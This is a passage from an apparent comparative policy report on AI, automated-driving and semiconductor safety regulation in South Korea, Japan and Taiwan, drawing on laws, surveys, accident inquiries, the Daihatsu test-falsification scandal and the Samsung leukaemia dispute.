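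The two sides disagreed again over the draft decree that filled in the law's details. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported in November that civic groups called the regulation virtually non-existent, while industry expected it to harm Korea's competitiveness in AI. They still framed the issue as the binary choice in the 2024 article, even after parliament had passed a law meant to serve both aims.

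The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, opens with the slogan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The cabinet wrote that Japan "cannot afford to fall behind" and admitted that investment already lagged behind that of some smaller economies. It also listed risks, including discrimination, crime and cyberattacks, but the reason it gave for addressing them was that people who feel safe will try AI, and more use will lead to more development.

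The plan also connects the slogan to at least one existing rule, the requirement to obtain people's consent before using their data for some kinds of AI development. The government wanted to review this requirement and send parliament an early bill amending the privacy law. It also promised a more general review of regulations on the assumption that people would be using AI. Buzna had likewise blamed South Korea's privacy law for a fall in the rankings. In both countries, the competitiveness argument seems to threaten privacy rules more directly than other existing rules.

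Taiwan News notes that President Lai's "AI island" slogan accompanies a programme called the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects. The slogan describes something to build and implies nothing about how to regulate it. Taiwan's law imposes few hard duties, but the slogan and the light law may both result from something else, such as the importance of chip exports to Taiwan's economy.

All three governments talk about their competitiveness, but only South Korea began with binding duties, so this talk can't explain the difference between them. It could still help explain why even the Korean law is lighter than the European Union's.

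### Why Japan changed course

In early 2024 the Japanese government seemed to favour strong regulation. Dogan Kosterit (2025), in *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, notes that this matched the international mood, as US President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act was on its way. In May 2025, however, the Japanese parliament passed a law that promotes AI and contains no penalties. Dogan Kosterit suggests this happened because major countries had begun to see strict rules as an obstacle to innovation and the Japanese government increasingly feared falling behind.

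Japan's rules changed less than the mood did. In April 2024, while ministers were still interested in binding rules, two ministries published non-binding guidelines on safety, fairness and transparency for companies that develop or use AI. Japan never had a binding AI law to give up. It kept the guidance and passed a law to promote AI instead of the stricter law that had been discussed.

The dates give some support to the foreign explanation, but only for the United States. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, four months before Japan passed its law. The EU was still on course for strict rules when Japanese lawmakers voted. It did not postpone its main duties for high-risk systems until late July 2026, according to *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026).

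The two explanations are also hard to separate. If American companies face fewer rules, a strict Japanese rule puts Japanese companies at a greater disadvantage. In the model of the previous section, the cost to industry, c, goes up, and the export benefit, e, may go down because fewer foreign markets demand safety. The government would then choose a weaker rule even if it cared no more about competitiveness than before. It would also talk about competitiveness more, because the problem had become more pressing. A researcher who counted words would find more talk of competitiveness followed by a weaker law, and might wrongly conclude that the talk caused the weaker law.

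Dogan Kosterit reports that some experts think lawmakers deliberately left out an enforcement mechanism to avoid discouraging investment. This is the best direct evidence of a competitiveness motive. Both houses of parliament passed nonbinding resolutions urging stronger measures against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), which fits the prediction that governments answer public demands with something softer than a refusal.

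The policy papers of Japan's ruling party from early 2024 would be a better test than the finished law. If its politicians were already promising an AI-friendly country while they planned binding duties, the slogan can't have ended those plans. If they adopted the slogan only after American policy changed, that change becomes a more likely explanation. In the meantime, South Korea is a useful comparison. It had the same fear of falling behind but still passed a binding law in December 2024, a month before Trump took office. The ministry's softer draft decree came after the American change. This timing fits the American explanation, although Korean companies were also lobbying for a lighter decree. In Japan, a government panel was proposing penalties by November 2026, less than a year after the cabinet adopted the Basic Plan.

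### Trust as something to sell

Competitiveness can also be an argument for safety. Japan's Basic Plan concedes that the country fell behind in investment and proposes to compete through "Trustworthy AI" instead. The government believes that foreigners admire Japanese society's reputation for trustworthiness. It wants to combine that reputation with good data from industry and health care, and plans ways to measure how well AI systems perform and how far people can trust them.

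Haggard and McKinney advise safety advocates to use the same language. Both are former American diplomats at an AI diplomacy network, and Henry Haggard is not the Haggard who wrote *Developmental States*. They argue that officials in Seoul and Tokyo will resist a safety proposal that looks like a foreign constraint on their national plans, but that the same proposal has a better chance if it promises to make Korean and Japanese AI easier to export. They insist that this is not "spin", because safety and prosperity coincide in these two countries.

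This advice on persuading officials comes from experience, but the article gives no example of a rule that became stricter because someone argued for it this way. The California effect suggests that the argument might work only if foreign buyers care about safety and can check it. The Basic Plan includes help for companies selling AI infrastructure to countries of the Global South, where a low price may matter more than safety. A government can also call its AI trustworthy without letting an independent body test it.

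The argument also has a domestic version. The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government-funded research body, surveyed 2,000 members of the public and 34 experts about generative AI. According to Digital Today, the institute concluded that Korea needs more users to be competitive, and that users see weak safety and protection laws as an obstacle. On this reasoning, a stricter law would help the industry grow. However, people who say they want better protection may start using AI without it, so the study would be more convincing if it had tracked whether they did.

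As with other exports, rules justified by the need for trust mainly protect customers. A model that works perfectly for the company that bought it could still help a criminal attack someone else, and the buyer has little reason to pay to prevent that. Anyone who wants rules for frontier AI therefore needs an argument beyond customer trust.

### What the public wants

In September and October 2025, the polling firm Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google. Of those surveyed, 70 per cent in South Korea and 67 per cent in Japan put innovation ahead of regulation, compared with a global figure of 58 per cent in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). With samples of this size, the gap between South Korea and Japan could easily be due to chance.

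The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. In an earlier round of the survey, Google and Ipsos' *Our life with AI*, people had to choose, "even if neither is exactly right", whether it was more important to foster advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to use regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Neither option mentions protecting people. Someone who wanted every medical AI system tested, but saw no reason to shield old industries from competition, would have to choose innovation. The question presents the same binary choice as the Korean debate, and the answers are weak evidence about support for safety rules.

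A separate survey, the AI Monitor by Ipsos (2026), asked about rules more directly. It covered 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April 2026. The table gives the percentages who agreed or, for the economy, expected an improvement.

| | South Korea | Japan | 32-country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited | 74 | 47 | 51 |
| AI products make me nervous | 40 | 31 | 50 |
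| Products should have to disclose that they use AI | 84 | 68 | 80 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my data | 36 | 30 | 47 |
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 75 | 48 | 72 |
| AI will improve my country's economy | 39 | 24 | 32 |

Koreans are among the most enthusiastic people in the survey about AI, but they are also more supportive than average of compulsory disclosure, so enthusiasm for AI doesn't rule out wanting rules for it. The official promises haven't convinced everyone, as only 39 per cent of Koreans expect AI to improve the national economy.

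Public opinion in Japan is harder to interpret. The cabinet wrote of public anxiety, but the Japanese were less nervous than people in any other surveyed country except Israel. They were also the least likely to claim a good understanding of AI and the least likely to want disclosure, though two-thirds still wanted it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* finds that Japanese respondents have little confidence in AI's power to improve their lives. Based on these figures, the Japanese seem more indifferent than afraid, and indifferent voters put little pressure on a government to tighten or loosen its rules.

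A larger Korean survey gives firmer evidence of demand for intervention. It covered 4,324 people aged 18 to 72 who use smartphones and the internet daily. According to Digital Today, 75.4 per cent thought the government should intervene when generative AI services act against the public interest. This is unsurprising, since few people would defend services that harm the public, and the question mentioned no drawbacks to intervening.

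Neither Ipsos survey included Taiwan, so these figures offer no comparison with public opinion there.

### Do arguments about a race change people's minds?

Unlike a survey, an experiment can test whether an argument changes people's opinions, by giving similar groups different arguments and comparing their answers. None of the experiments described here took place in South Korea, Japan or Taiwan.

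The closest experiment is an American one, published in 2019, before most people had used anything like ChatGPT. Everyone in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some also read one of three short news articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk to warn that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third gave a similar warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to the good of humanity. The researchers asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers, for example through common safety standards.

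The nationalist article barely changed people's answers. Only the warning with Musk's quotation had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. Many people wanted both policies, and the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so the public in this experiment did not see the binary choice that politicians often present. But everyone had read about an arms race before answering, so the experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects people who haven't just been reminded of it. It also concerned weapons and war more than industry.

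Later American polling is consistent with this. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than other voters. The poll used a forced choice and had no comparison group that was asked the question without mention of China, so it measures voters' preferences but not whether the argument about China changes them.

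Framing can change opinion on AI rules in other contexts. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Optimistic messages about national wealth might have a similar effect, but this is untested.

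*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and asked how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk, and people who knew more about it, supported regulation more strongly. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference. Koreans are more nervous about AI than the Japanese and more confident that they understand it, which fits their stronger wish for disclosure. But two countries are far too few to confirm the pattern, and people who feel they understand AI may not know much about it.

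Parliament may act against even a clear public preference. ITIF describes TADA, a Korean ride-hailing service that opened in 2018 using vans with hired drivers. In a December 2019 survey, 49 per cent of South Koreans supported it, and the competition authority opposed a ban. Taxi drivers protested, and some set themselves on fire. In March 2020, just before a general election, the ruling and opposition parties voted together for a law that ended the service. The taxi drivers were a small group with much to lose, and they influenced the parties more than public opinion or the appeal to innovation did.

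## The record in automated driving

Automated driving is a good test of whether governments go easy on industries they favour, because South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all want their firms to succeed in it. But they also have reasons to be strict. A self-driving car's mistakes can kill someone in full view of the public, and Korean and Japanese carmakers depend heavily on foreign buyers.

Promoters of automated driving in Japan use safety as an argument for the technology, whereas the country's nuclear promoters treated new safety rules as a threat. *自動運転の普及・拡大に向けた取組みについて* (家邉, 2025) lists fewer accidents and stronger international competitiveness among the expected benefits of automated driving. The slides, by the head of the transport ministry's automated-driving office, attribute about 96 per cent of Japan's fatal road accidents in 2024 to drivers who broke a traffic rule. That figure doesn't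 show how many of those accidents a computer would have avoided, and computers also make mistakes that people don't.

### Levels 3 and 4

Engineers grade driving automation in levels from 0 to 5. The levels differ mainly in who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. The table follows the definitions in *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), a report by Japan's official committee for investigating automated-vehicle accidents (自動運転車事故調査委員会).

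| Level | What the system does in the conditions it was built for | Who deals with trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Does all the driving | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving | The system |

Level 5 is Level 4 without any limit on roads or conditions. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is Level 4. A bus that steers itself while an employee watches the road is only Level 2, even if passengers think of it as self-driving.

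### Who gives permission

Japan allowed Level 3 vehicles on its roads through two amendments in 2019. One changed the traffic law to let drivers stop watching the road while the system was in control. The other added automated driving devices to the equipment that must meet national vehicle standards. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) then wrote the standards. Its *道路運送車両の保安基準等の一部を改正する省令等について* (2020) explains that they cover the safety of the driving program and its protection against cyberattack. MLIT approves each device only for stated conditions. Government slides from 2018, *自動運転の実現に向けた政府の取組*, gave low speed, a fixed route and daylight as examples.

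Since April 2023, anyone who wants to run a Level 4 vehicle with no driver has also needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. According to *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*, an outline of the permit system, the applicant must submit a plan that explains how it will carry out its duties and what it will do when the driving system can't handle a situation. The commission consults MLIT and the local mayor before deciding. It can later suspend or revoke the permit, and running a driverless service without one is a crime.

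The first service to get through this process was in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture. An electric golf cart ran at 12 kilometres per hour along a two-kilometre path, following a cable laid under it. MLIT's *国内初！運転者を配置しないレベル４での自動運転移動サービスの開始について* (2023) lists three approvals. MLIT's regional office approved the vehicle on 30 March 2023 and, on 2 May, registered the operator to carry paying passengers. The police commission granted its permit on 11 May, and the service opened ten days later.

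MLIT had a stake in the cart it was judging, because it and the trade and industry ministry, METI, had run the trials for which a national research institute developed the vehicle. The police commission had no such stake, so its permit was the more independent check. Japan also separates promoting an industry from regulating it better here than it did in nuclear power before 2011, because METI promotes the car industry but does not set the vehicle standards.

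The government did not let its targets override this system. In 2018 it aimed to have Level 4 services in limited areas by 2020. In its 2020 roadmap, it moved that date to about 2022 and planned to have such services across the country by about 2025. The Eiheiji service opened in 2023, using a cart that travels more slowly than most cyclists. The technology was also late, so the delay doesn't prove that officials were insisting on safety. But they created a permit system for Level 4 services, even though allowing them to run without permits would have made the target date easier to meet.

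South Korea started with a law to promote and support the commercialisation of autonomous vehicles, which parliament passed in April 2019 and which took effect a year later. It lets the transport ministry designate pilot zones, where companies can carry paying passengers and the ministry can waive some vehicle standards. The zones are a form of regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends some rules for a supervised trial.

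In January 2020 South Korea's transport ministry issued a safety standard for Level 3 cars, which it called the first in the world. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds to a request to take over, the car must slow down and switch on its hazard lights. Korea relies on self-certification for ordinary cars. The manufacturer declares that a model meets the standards, and the ministry tests cars already on sale, whereas Japan's MLIT approves a model before it goes on sale. Korea has no complete standard for Level 4, so since 2025 companies have needed the ministry's certification before selling such vehicles to other businesses.

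After a crash in Korea, the owner's insurer pays the victim and can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A committee under the transport ministry can examine the vehicle's recorded data. The ministry has a dual mandate, because it promotes the industry while also certifying its vehicles and housing the committee that investigates its accidents.

Taiwan passed a sandbox law in 2018 for unmanned vehicles on land, on water and in the air. A company applies to the Ministry of Economic Affairs with a description of the experiment, its risks and how it will control them. The ministry can exempt the company from traffic laws for a limited period, and it can end an experiment that becomes dangerous. Because the ministry's main task is to promote industry, the body that approves experiments is less independent in Taiwan than in South Korea or Japan.

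Taiwan reviews cars for ordinary buyers through a separate channel, the Vehicle Safety Certification Center, which works with the transport ministry. Shu (2026), in *Tesla files for supervised Full Self-Driving approval with Taiwan regulator*, reports that Tesla applied to the center in June 2026. Tesla's system is Level 2, so Taiwan reviews even driver assistance before it reaches customers. Driverless public transport is at an early stage. Taipei plans to test autonomous buses on 15 bus lanes in late 2027, after trials on closed sites (Focus Taiwan, *Taipei plans to launch autonomous bus trials in H2 2027*, 2026).

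### The Paralympic shuttle and the Eiheiji cart

On 26 August 2021 a Toyota e-Palette shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, at a crossing in the Paralympic village in Tokyo. His injuries were slight, but he had to withdraw from his event. The shuttle was Level 2, with a Toyota employee on board who was responsible for watching the road, although news reports called it driverless.

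Toyota stopped the shuttles for five days. When they came back on 31 August, each had two safety staff instead of one, operators could control the speed, and the warning sounds were louder. The number of guides at busy crossings rose from six to 20, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021).

The official inquiry held its first interview two days after the shuttles had returned to service. MLIT and the National Police Agency had chosen the case because of the press coverage, and the committee published its report in September 2023, two years after the accident. It found that several causes had combined. The shuttle had slowed for the crossing, and the driver had told it to continue. The software then monitored only the crossing and ignored people on the pavement beside it. The driver saw Kitazono approaching but pressed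 the slow-down button too late.

The human arrangements around the shuttle had also failed. Toyota had asked for traffic lights at crossings, but the organisers used guides instead. Pedestrians had priority, yet the security company had trained its guides to hold back pedestrians rather than vehicles. Investigators could not interview Kitazono or the guide, because neither consented. They also lacked the detailed sensor data from the moment of impact, because the emergency stop button cut all power to the vehicle and erased the data before the computer had stored it.

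The committee recommended that vehicles reliably preserve such data and that the authorities review the police permits for trials of this kind. The recommendations created no new duties and came five months after the Level 4 permit system had taken effect. Toyota itself had made the changes that protected athletes in 2021.

The second accident, on 29 October 2023, was much milder. The Eiheiji cart, with no driver and four passengers, touched the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 kilometres per hour and made an emergency stop. Nobody was hurt. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the town, after investigating, attributed the accident to the cart's failure to recognise the bicycle visually and planned to improve its recognition. The service did not resume until March 2024.

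The Eiheiji service stopped for more than four months over a scratched pedal, while Toyota's service at the Games stopped for five days after an athlete was injured. Toyota could respond by adding people, but Eiheiji had promised a service without a driver, so it had to correct the software. The Games also needed transport immediately, whereas a tourist path could wait. The comparison suggests that officials and operators were cautious about the first Level 4 service, but the town both ran the service and investigated it, so the investigation was hardly independent.

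In theory, rules should tighten within about two years of a visible accident. These two cases offer little support for that, since operators made the immediate changes, not lawmakers. They are also a weak test, because neither accident killed or seriously injured anyone.

### Small crashes and too little data

In the government-supported trials it follows, MLIT counted one accident or incident linked to the automated-driving function in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. MLIT's *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025) attributes the rise to the growing scale of the trials. It also warns that the figures include only cases known to the authorities and are not national totals. Without the distance driven, the figures cannot show whether the vehicles became safer or more dangerous.

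One crash on a trial in western Tokyo was more worrying than it appears from these counts. On 29 August 2025 a bus in Hachioji suddenly turned left at about 20 kilometres per hour and hit a roadside tree. Three of the 15 people on board were slightly injured. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), the software had used an out-of-date target position and steered sharply back towards it, and the collision-avoidance function did not act. The design fault had been there since development, and the developer's own tests had missed it. The bus was running at Level 2, but the same model had already received Level 4 approval elsewhere. Software can differ between vehicles of one model, so the approved ones may not have had the fault.

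A similar accident had happened in Hitachi in December 2020, when a bus swerved into a guardrail because staff had forgotten to restart the device that tracks the vehicle's position. Nagoya University (2022) included the accident in a list of Japanese cases, along with one from 2018 whose detailed causes nobody had published, which left other operators to discover the same weakness for themselves.

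Some local authorities do investigate thoroughly. In May 2026 an automated bus with no passengers scraped a kerb at Komatsu station. The city put a replacement vehicle on the route, checked the steering equipment and re-enacted the accident, first at a depot and then at the station. Komatsu City's *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の調査結果及び運行再開について* (2026) announced the findings and the bus's return to service at the end of July, eleven weeks after the accident.

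Data from Korea are no better for judging safety. Kakao Mobility collected more than 13,000 kilometres of driving data in Gangnam, a district of Seoul, between March and September 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Kakao Mobility honing self-driving tech to bring robotaxi to everyday use*). Suppose that human drivers injure someone once every million kilometres. A system ten times as dangerous would still have about an 88 per cent chance of injuring nobody over 13,000 kilometres, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that a system is safe. A regulator has to rely on other evidence, such as simulations and closed-track tests, and most of it comes from the company.

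### An international rule that Japan helped to write

Japan's strictest driving rule is UN Regulation 157, which a UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2020. It was the first international standard for Level 3 automated driving. At first it covered only cars that kept to one lane of a motorway at up to 60 kilometres per hour, which in practice meant driving in traffic jams. The system must give the driver time to take over, stop the car safely if the driver does not respond, and record who was in control.

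Japanese officials had a large part in writing it. 多田's *自動運転の実現に向けた国土交通省自動車局の取組み* shows that Japan was vice-chair of the UN group on automated driving and co-chaired the expert groups on cybersecurity, data recording and the certification of automated driving. The government's 2018 policy had set the goal of leading the discussion of international safety standards, and it valued automated driving partly for its contribution to international competitiveness.

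Exporters benefit from such a rule because Japan belongs to a UN agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. A carmaker that passes one demanding test can sell in many countries without repeating it. In the earlier model, an international standard increases e, the benefit that safety brings abroad, and lowers c, the cost of complying. Japan then adopted the regulation at home, so Japanese buyers got the same protection as foreign ones. This resembles the California effect, except that Japan helped to write the foreign rule instead of adapting to it.

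A country that helps to write a standard can shape it to suit its own firms. In November 2020 Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) approved the world's first Level 3 car for sale, a Honda whose system worked only in motorway traffic jams. Limiting the rule to traffic jams was cautious, and it was also convenient for Honda. It is impossible to tell from the rule's text alone whether regulators meant to be cautious, to help Honda, or both.

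The commercial gain was also small at first. Honda leased only 100 of the cars, all in Japan, and the first car approved under Regulation 157 itself was a German Mercedes. The United States, Japan's largest car market abroad, is not part of the agreement. The stronger argument for Japan's strategy is that taking part remained worthwhile. In 2022 the forum extended the regulation to buses and trucks, according to MLIT's *バスやトラックの自動運転に対応した基準を策定しました！* (2022), and it also agreed to higher speeds and lane changes.

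Japan went on to co-chair the group that wrote Regulation 185, the first global rule for fully driverless systems, which the forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must make a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but cautioned that they were a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

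### When carmakers falsified their tests

A safety case depends on reliable tests, and Japan had recently learned that it could not take carmakers' tests on trust. In December 2023 an outside committee found 174 irregularities, some decades old, in the certification tests of Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota. In some crash tests, Daihatsu had set off the airbags with a timer, although the cars on sale used a sensor. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and MLIT revoked its approval of three of them.

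MLIT then told other manufacturers to check their own records. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported irregularities. Not all of these made a car look safer than it was. Toyota had run some tests under harsher conditions than the law required and argued that the cars were safe. The harsher tests give some support to the claim that a particular car protects its passengers, but less to the claim that officials can rely on what a company submits, because a regulator that receives results from the wrong test does not know what it has approved.

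Once the cheating was public, MLIT inspected the companies and halted sales, which hurt some of Japan's most important manufacturers. But it had failed for many years to notice the cheating at Daihatsu. The law required cars to be approved before sale, so anyone who read only the law would have thought Japan strict.

Driving software makes this weakness more serious. An inspector can check a crash test by repeating it with another car. A company's claim that its software behaves well in millions of simulated situations is much harder to check, because the inspector would need the simulator, the software and enough engineers to judge both. Regulation 185 requires more evidence than older vehicle rules did, but most of it still comes from the company.

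### Driverless taxis and the review of 2026

By late 2026 both Japan and Korea were preparing for driverless taxis in large cities. The American company Waymo, the taxi app GO and the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu have run trials in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025, with drivers on board. They want to start a Level 4 service in 2027 and expand it to about 100 vehicles, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Toyota has also partnered with Waymo for a 2027 service, but they have not chosen a location.

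On 19 November 2026 MLIT published draft rules for cars with no driver's seat. 日本時事新聞's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分 国交省が省令案で意見募集* (2026) describes a new category for cars that can't go faster than 6 kilometres per hour unless their automated system is driving. MLIT would drop requirements that make no sense for these cars, such as driver's mirrors, and would exempt vehicles that carry no people from the rules on seats and seat belts. The stated aim is to help manufacturers mass-produce robotaxis, according to IT之家's *日本拟修订汽车安全认证标准，为L4、L5级自动驾驶车辆量产铺路* (2026), which relays a report in Nikkei Asia.

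The draft also adds duties. It would bring Regulation 185 into Japanese law and require applicants to document how they manage safety before launch and once their vehicles are on the road. They would still need the police permit. The aim of competitiveness has thus led Japan to propose removing obsolete rules and tightening others in the same document. Public comments close on 19 December and MLIT plans to issue the rules on 25 December, which leaves only six days to consider objections.

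In November, Japan's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began looking for rules that hinder automated driving, as part of a wider review covering AI. It expects to make recommendations around May 2027. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked it to help companies "take on new challenges", according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. If the council recommends weaker permit requirements or less evidence before launch, that would support the theory that competitiveness erodes safety better than anything in Japan's driving rules so far.

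Japan has few outside experts on automated driving, and they tend to sit on the same committees as industry representatives. MLIT's *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ概要（案）* lists the ten members of a working group on how to bring automated vehicles into use. One represented the carmakers' association, and two others had served on the committee that investigated the Paralympic accident. Their experience is useful for planning deployment, but members of the next accident inquiry might have to judge arrangements they had recommended themselves.

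The Korean government wants Level 4 vehicles in commercial use by 2027. At the end of November 2026, the transport ministry was starting a trial on ordinary roads in Gwangju, with 200 cars planned by January. Safety drivers will stay on board through the first half of 2027 (Ko, 2026, *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial*). The city of Seoul plans to have 500 Level 4 buses by 2030 but has set aside 2027 and 2028 for development and safety tests (Lee, 2026, *Seoul prepares for driverless future with 500 autonomous buses by 2030*). Korea might meet its 2027 goal with a small service in one zone, but Seoul's buses, at least, will come later.

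Hyundai, the national champion, is starting its Level 4 taxis in the United States (The Korea Daily, 2026, *Hyundai autonomous driving*), while the Chinese company Pony.ai plans to bring 200 robotaxis to Korea by 2028, beginning with ten cars for certification (Lee, 2026, *Pony.ai to bring 200 Level 4 robotaxis to Korea by 2028*). If Korean law gave domestic champions much softer duties than foreigners, one would expect the opposite pattern. The government favours its own firms through industrial policy more than through safety rules, by expanding pilot projects for locally developed driving AI (Lee, 2026, *Korea expands autonomous driving AI tests*). Waymo's central place in Tokyo suggests much the same about Japan.

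Korean bus and taxi drivers are also pressing for caution. *Bus, taxi workers feel vulnerable over self-driving future* (Jung, 2026) reports that their unions want safeguards and a say in policy, partly for safety and partly to protect jobs. Taxi drivers helped end the ride-hailing service TADA in 2020. If they slow robotaxis as well, Korea's rules may look stricter for reasons that have little to do with crashes.

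### How strict are the driving rules?

The table judges the rules for Levels 3 and 4 on the six dimensions of stringency.

| Dimension | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding standards and permits | Binding, but the ministry can waive some standards in pilot zones | Binding terms for each experiment, in place of ordinary traffic law |
| Scope | Wide, and covers foreign firms | Wide, and covers foreign firms | Wide for experiments, including boats and drones |
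| Timing | Approval before launch | Level 3 cars checked after sale, Level 4 certified before | Approval before an experiment |
| Sanctions | Serious, including loss of a permit | Recalls, fines and loss of permission | Mainly the end of the experiment |
| Independence | Mixed: MLIT also promotes the technology, but the police commission does not | Weak, as one ministry has both tasks | Weak, as the industry ministry decides |
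| Actual enforcement | Careful about first launches, poor at detecting false tests | Too little published evidence to judge | Too little published evidence to judge |

In all three countries, the written rules are stronger than the arrangements for checking compliance. Japan is the strictest, mainly because a company needs approval from two authorities before it can remove the driver. Its main weakness is that the evidence those authorities receive may be unreliable.

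Japan's government talked about competitiveness throughout, from the 2018 policy to Takaichi's instructions to the council, but it still adopted binding rules. Export markets are a plausible reason, since a carmaker gains from an approval that foreign governments accept. A simpler explanation is that Japan already had a system for regulating vehicle safety. Its standards date from 1951, and when driving software arrived, MLIT already had test tracks, inspectors and the power to stop sales. It only had to add one more device to the list of parts that needed approval. Officials who wanted weak rules for automated cars would have had to argue for an exception to a system that the public took for granted.

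## The record in semiconductor manufacturing

A chip factory may make workers ill years after they leave, whereas a self-driving car causes harm immediately and in public. South Korea and Taiwan prize chips above any other industry, and Japan is spending heavily to rebuild its own chip industry. If governments are lenient with favoured industries, we would expect them to be lenient with chipmakers. Foreign buyers do little to prevent this leniency, because dangerous working conditions don't make the chips work any worse.

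Chipmakers build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. They coat each wafer with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on the film, etch the wafer with acid or gas and fire charged atoms into it, repeating these steps many times. The work involves solvents, toxic gases and radiation. Clean rooms keep dust off the wafers but do not necessarily protect workers from vapours.

### The Samsung leukaemia dispute

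Hwang Yu-mi went to work at Samsung's Giheung plant in 2003, straight from school, and dipped wafers in chemical baths. She died of leukaemia in March 2007, aged 22. A colleague at the same work station had died of leukaemia the year before. Hwang's father, Hwang Sang-gi, a taxi driver, helped found a group to support sick chip workers and their families, which became known as SHARPS (Banolim in Korean).

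A state insurance fund compensates Korean workers for occupational disease, but at the time claimants had to show that the job had caused the illness, and the employer held most of the relevant data. The fund rejected the Hwang family's claim, and the family sued along with four other claimants. In June 2011 a Seoul court ruled for the families of Hwang and a colleague who had also died, and against the other three claimants. An appeal court upheld both awards in 2014.

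The Supreme Court went further in August 2017, in the case of a woman who developed multiple sclerosis after working in a Samsung display factory. It held that judges could count missing evidence in the worker's favour if the company had refused to provide it or officials had investigated badly, which meant employers had less to gain from secrecy.

Samsung and SHARPS were negotiating through a mediation committee led by a retired Supreme Court justice. In January 2016, Samsung (2016) announced that the two sides had agreed on an independent body to oversee workplace safety at its chip plants. They still disagreed on compensation, and SHARPS had been holding a sit-in at Samsung's headquarters since the previous October. In July 2018 both sides promised to accept the committee's decision. GoodElectronics' *Samsung to compensate infirm workers from 1984 onward, arbitration decision demands*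 reports that the decision, on 1 November, covered workers as far back as 1984 and required a Samsung representative to apologise in public.

Kim Ki-nam, Samsung's co-president, made the apology on 23 November. Under the deal, the company would pay up to 150 million won (about US$130,000) for each case. It covered 16 types of cancer, other diseases such as multiple sclerosis, miscarriages, and congenital illness in workers' children, according to DW's *Samsung deal to compensate factory cancer victims* (2018). Samsung admitted that it had failed to manage health threats properly, but not that its chemicals caused the diseases.

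The settlement came more than eleven years after Hwang's death and resulted more from court rulings and a campaign by victims than from the work of safety inspectors. Because it was a private agreement, it placed no duty on other chipmakers.

### What the cancer studies found

The first official investigations concluded that leukaemia had not increased among chip workers, but they were based on very few deaths. One covered eight factories from 1998 to 2008 and found that seven women had died of leukaemia, compared with about five expected deaths. That difference could easily be due to chance or to a real risk well above normal. Another investigation, of seven sick workers, found extremely low levels of benzene and radiation in their plants, but the measurements dated from 2008 to 2010, after some of the workers had fallen ill.

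In May 2019 the Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency (KOSHA) published a much larger study, which followed about 200,000 workers over ten years at nine factories owned by six chipmakers, including Samsung and SK hynix. The table shows the risk of leukaemia among the women as a multiple of the risk in two comparison groups, as reported in Clarke's *Korea's chip industry has exposed women to leukemia risk*.

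| | Compared with the general population | Compared with all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Getting leukaemia | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Dying of leukaemia | 1.71 | 2.3 |

The second column is higher because workers are healthier on average than the whole population, which includes people too ill to work. Researchers call this the healthy worker effect. It can hide a workplace danger if they compare workers only with the general public.

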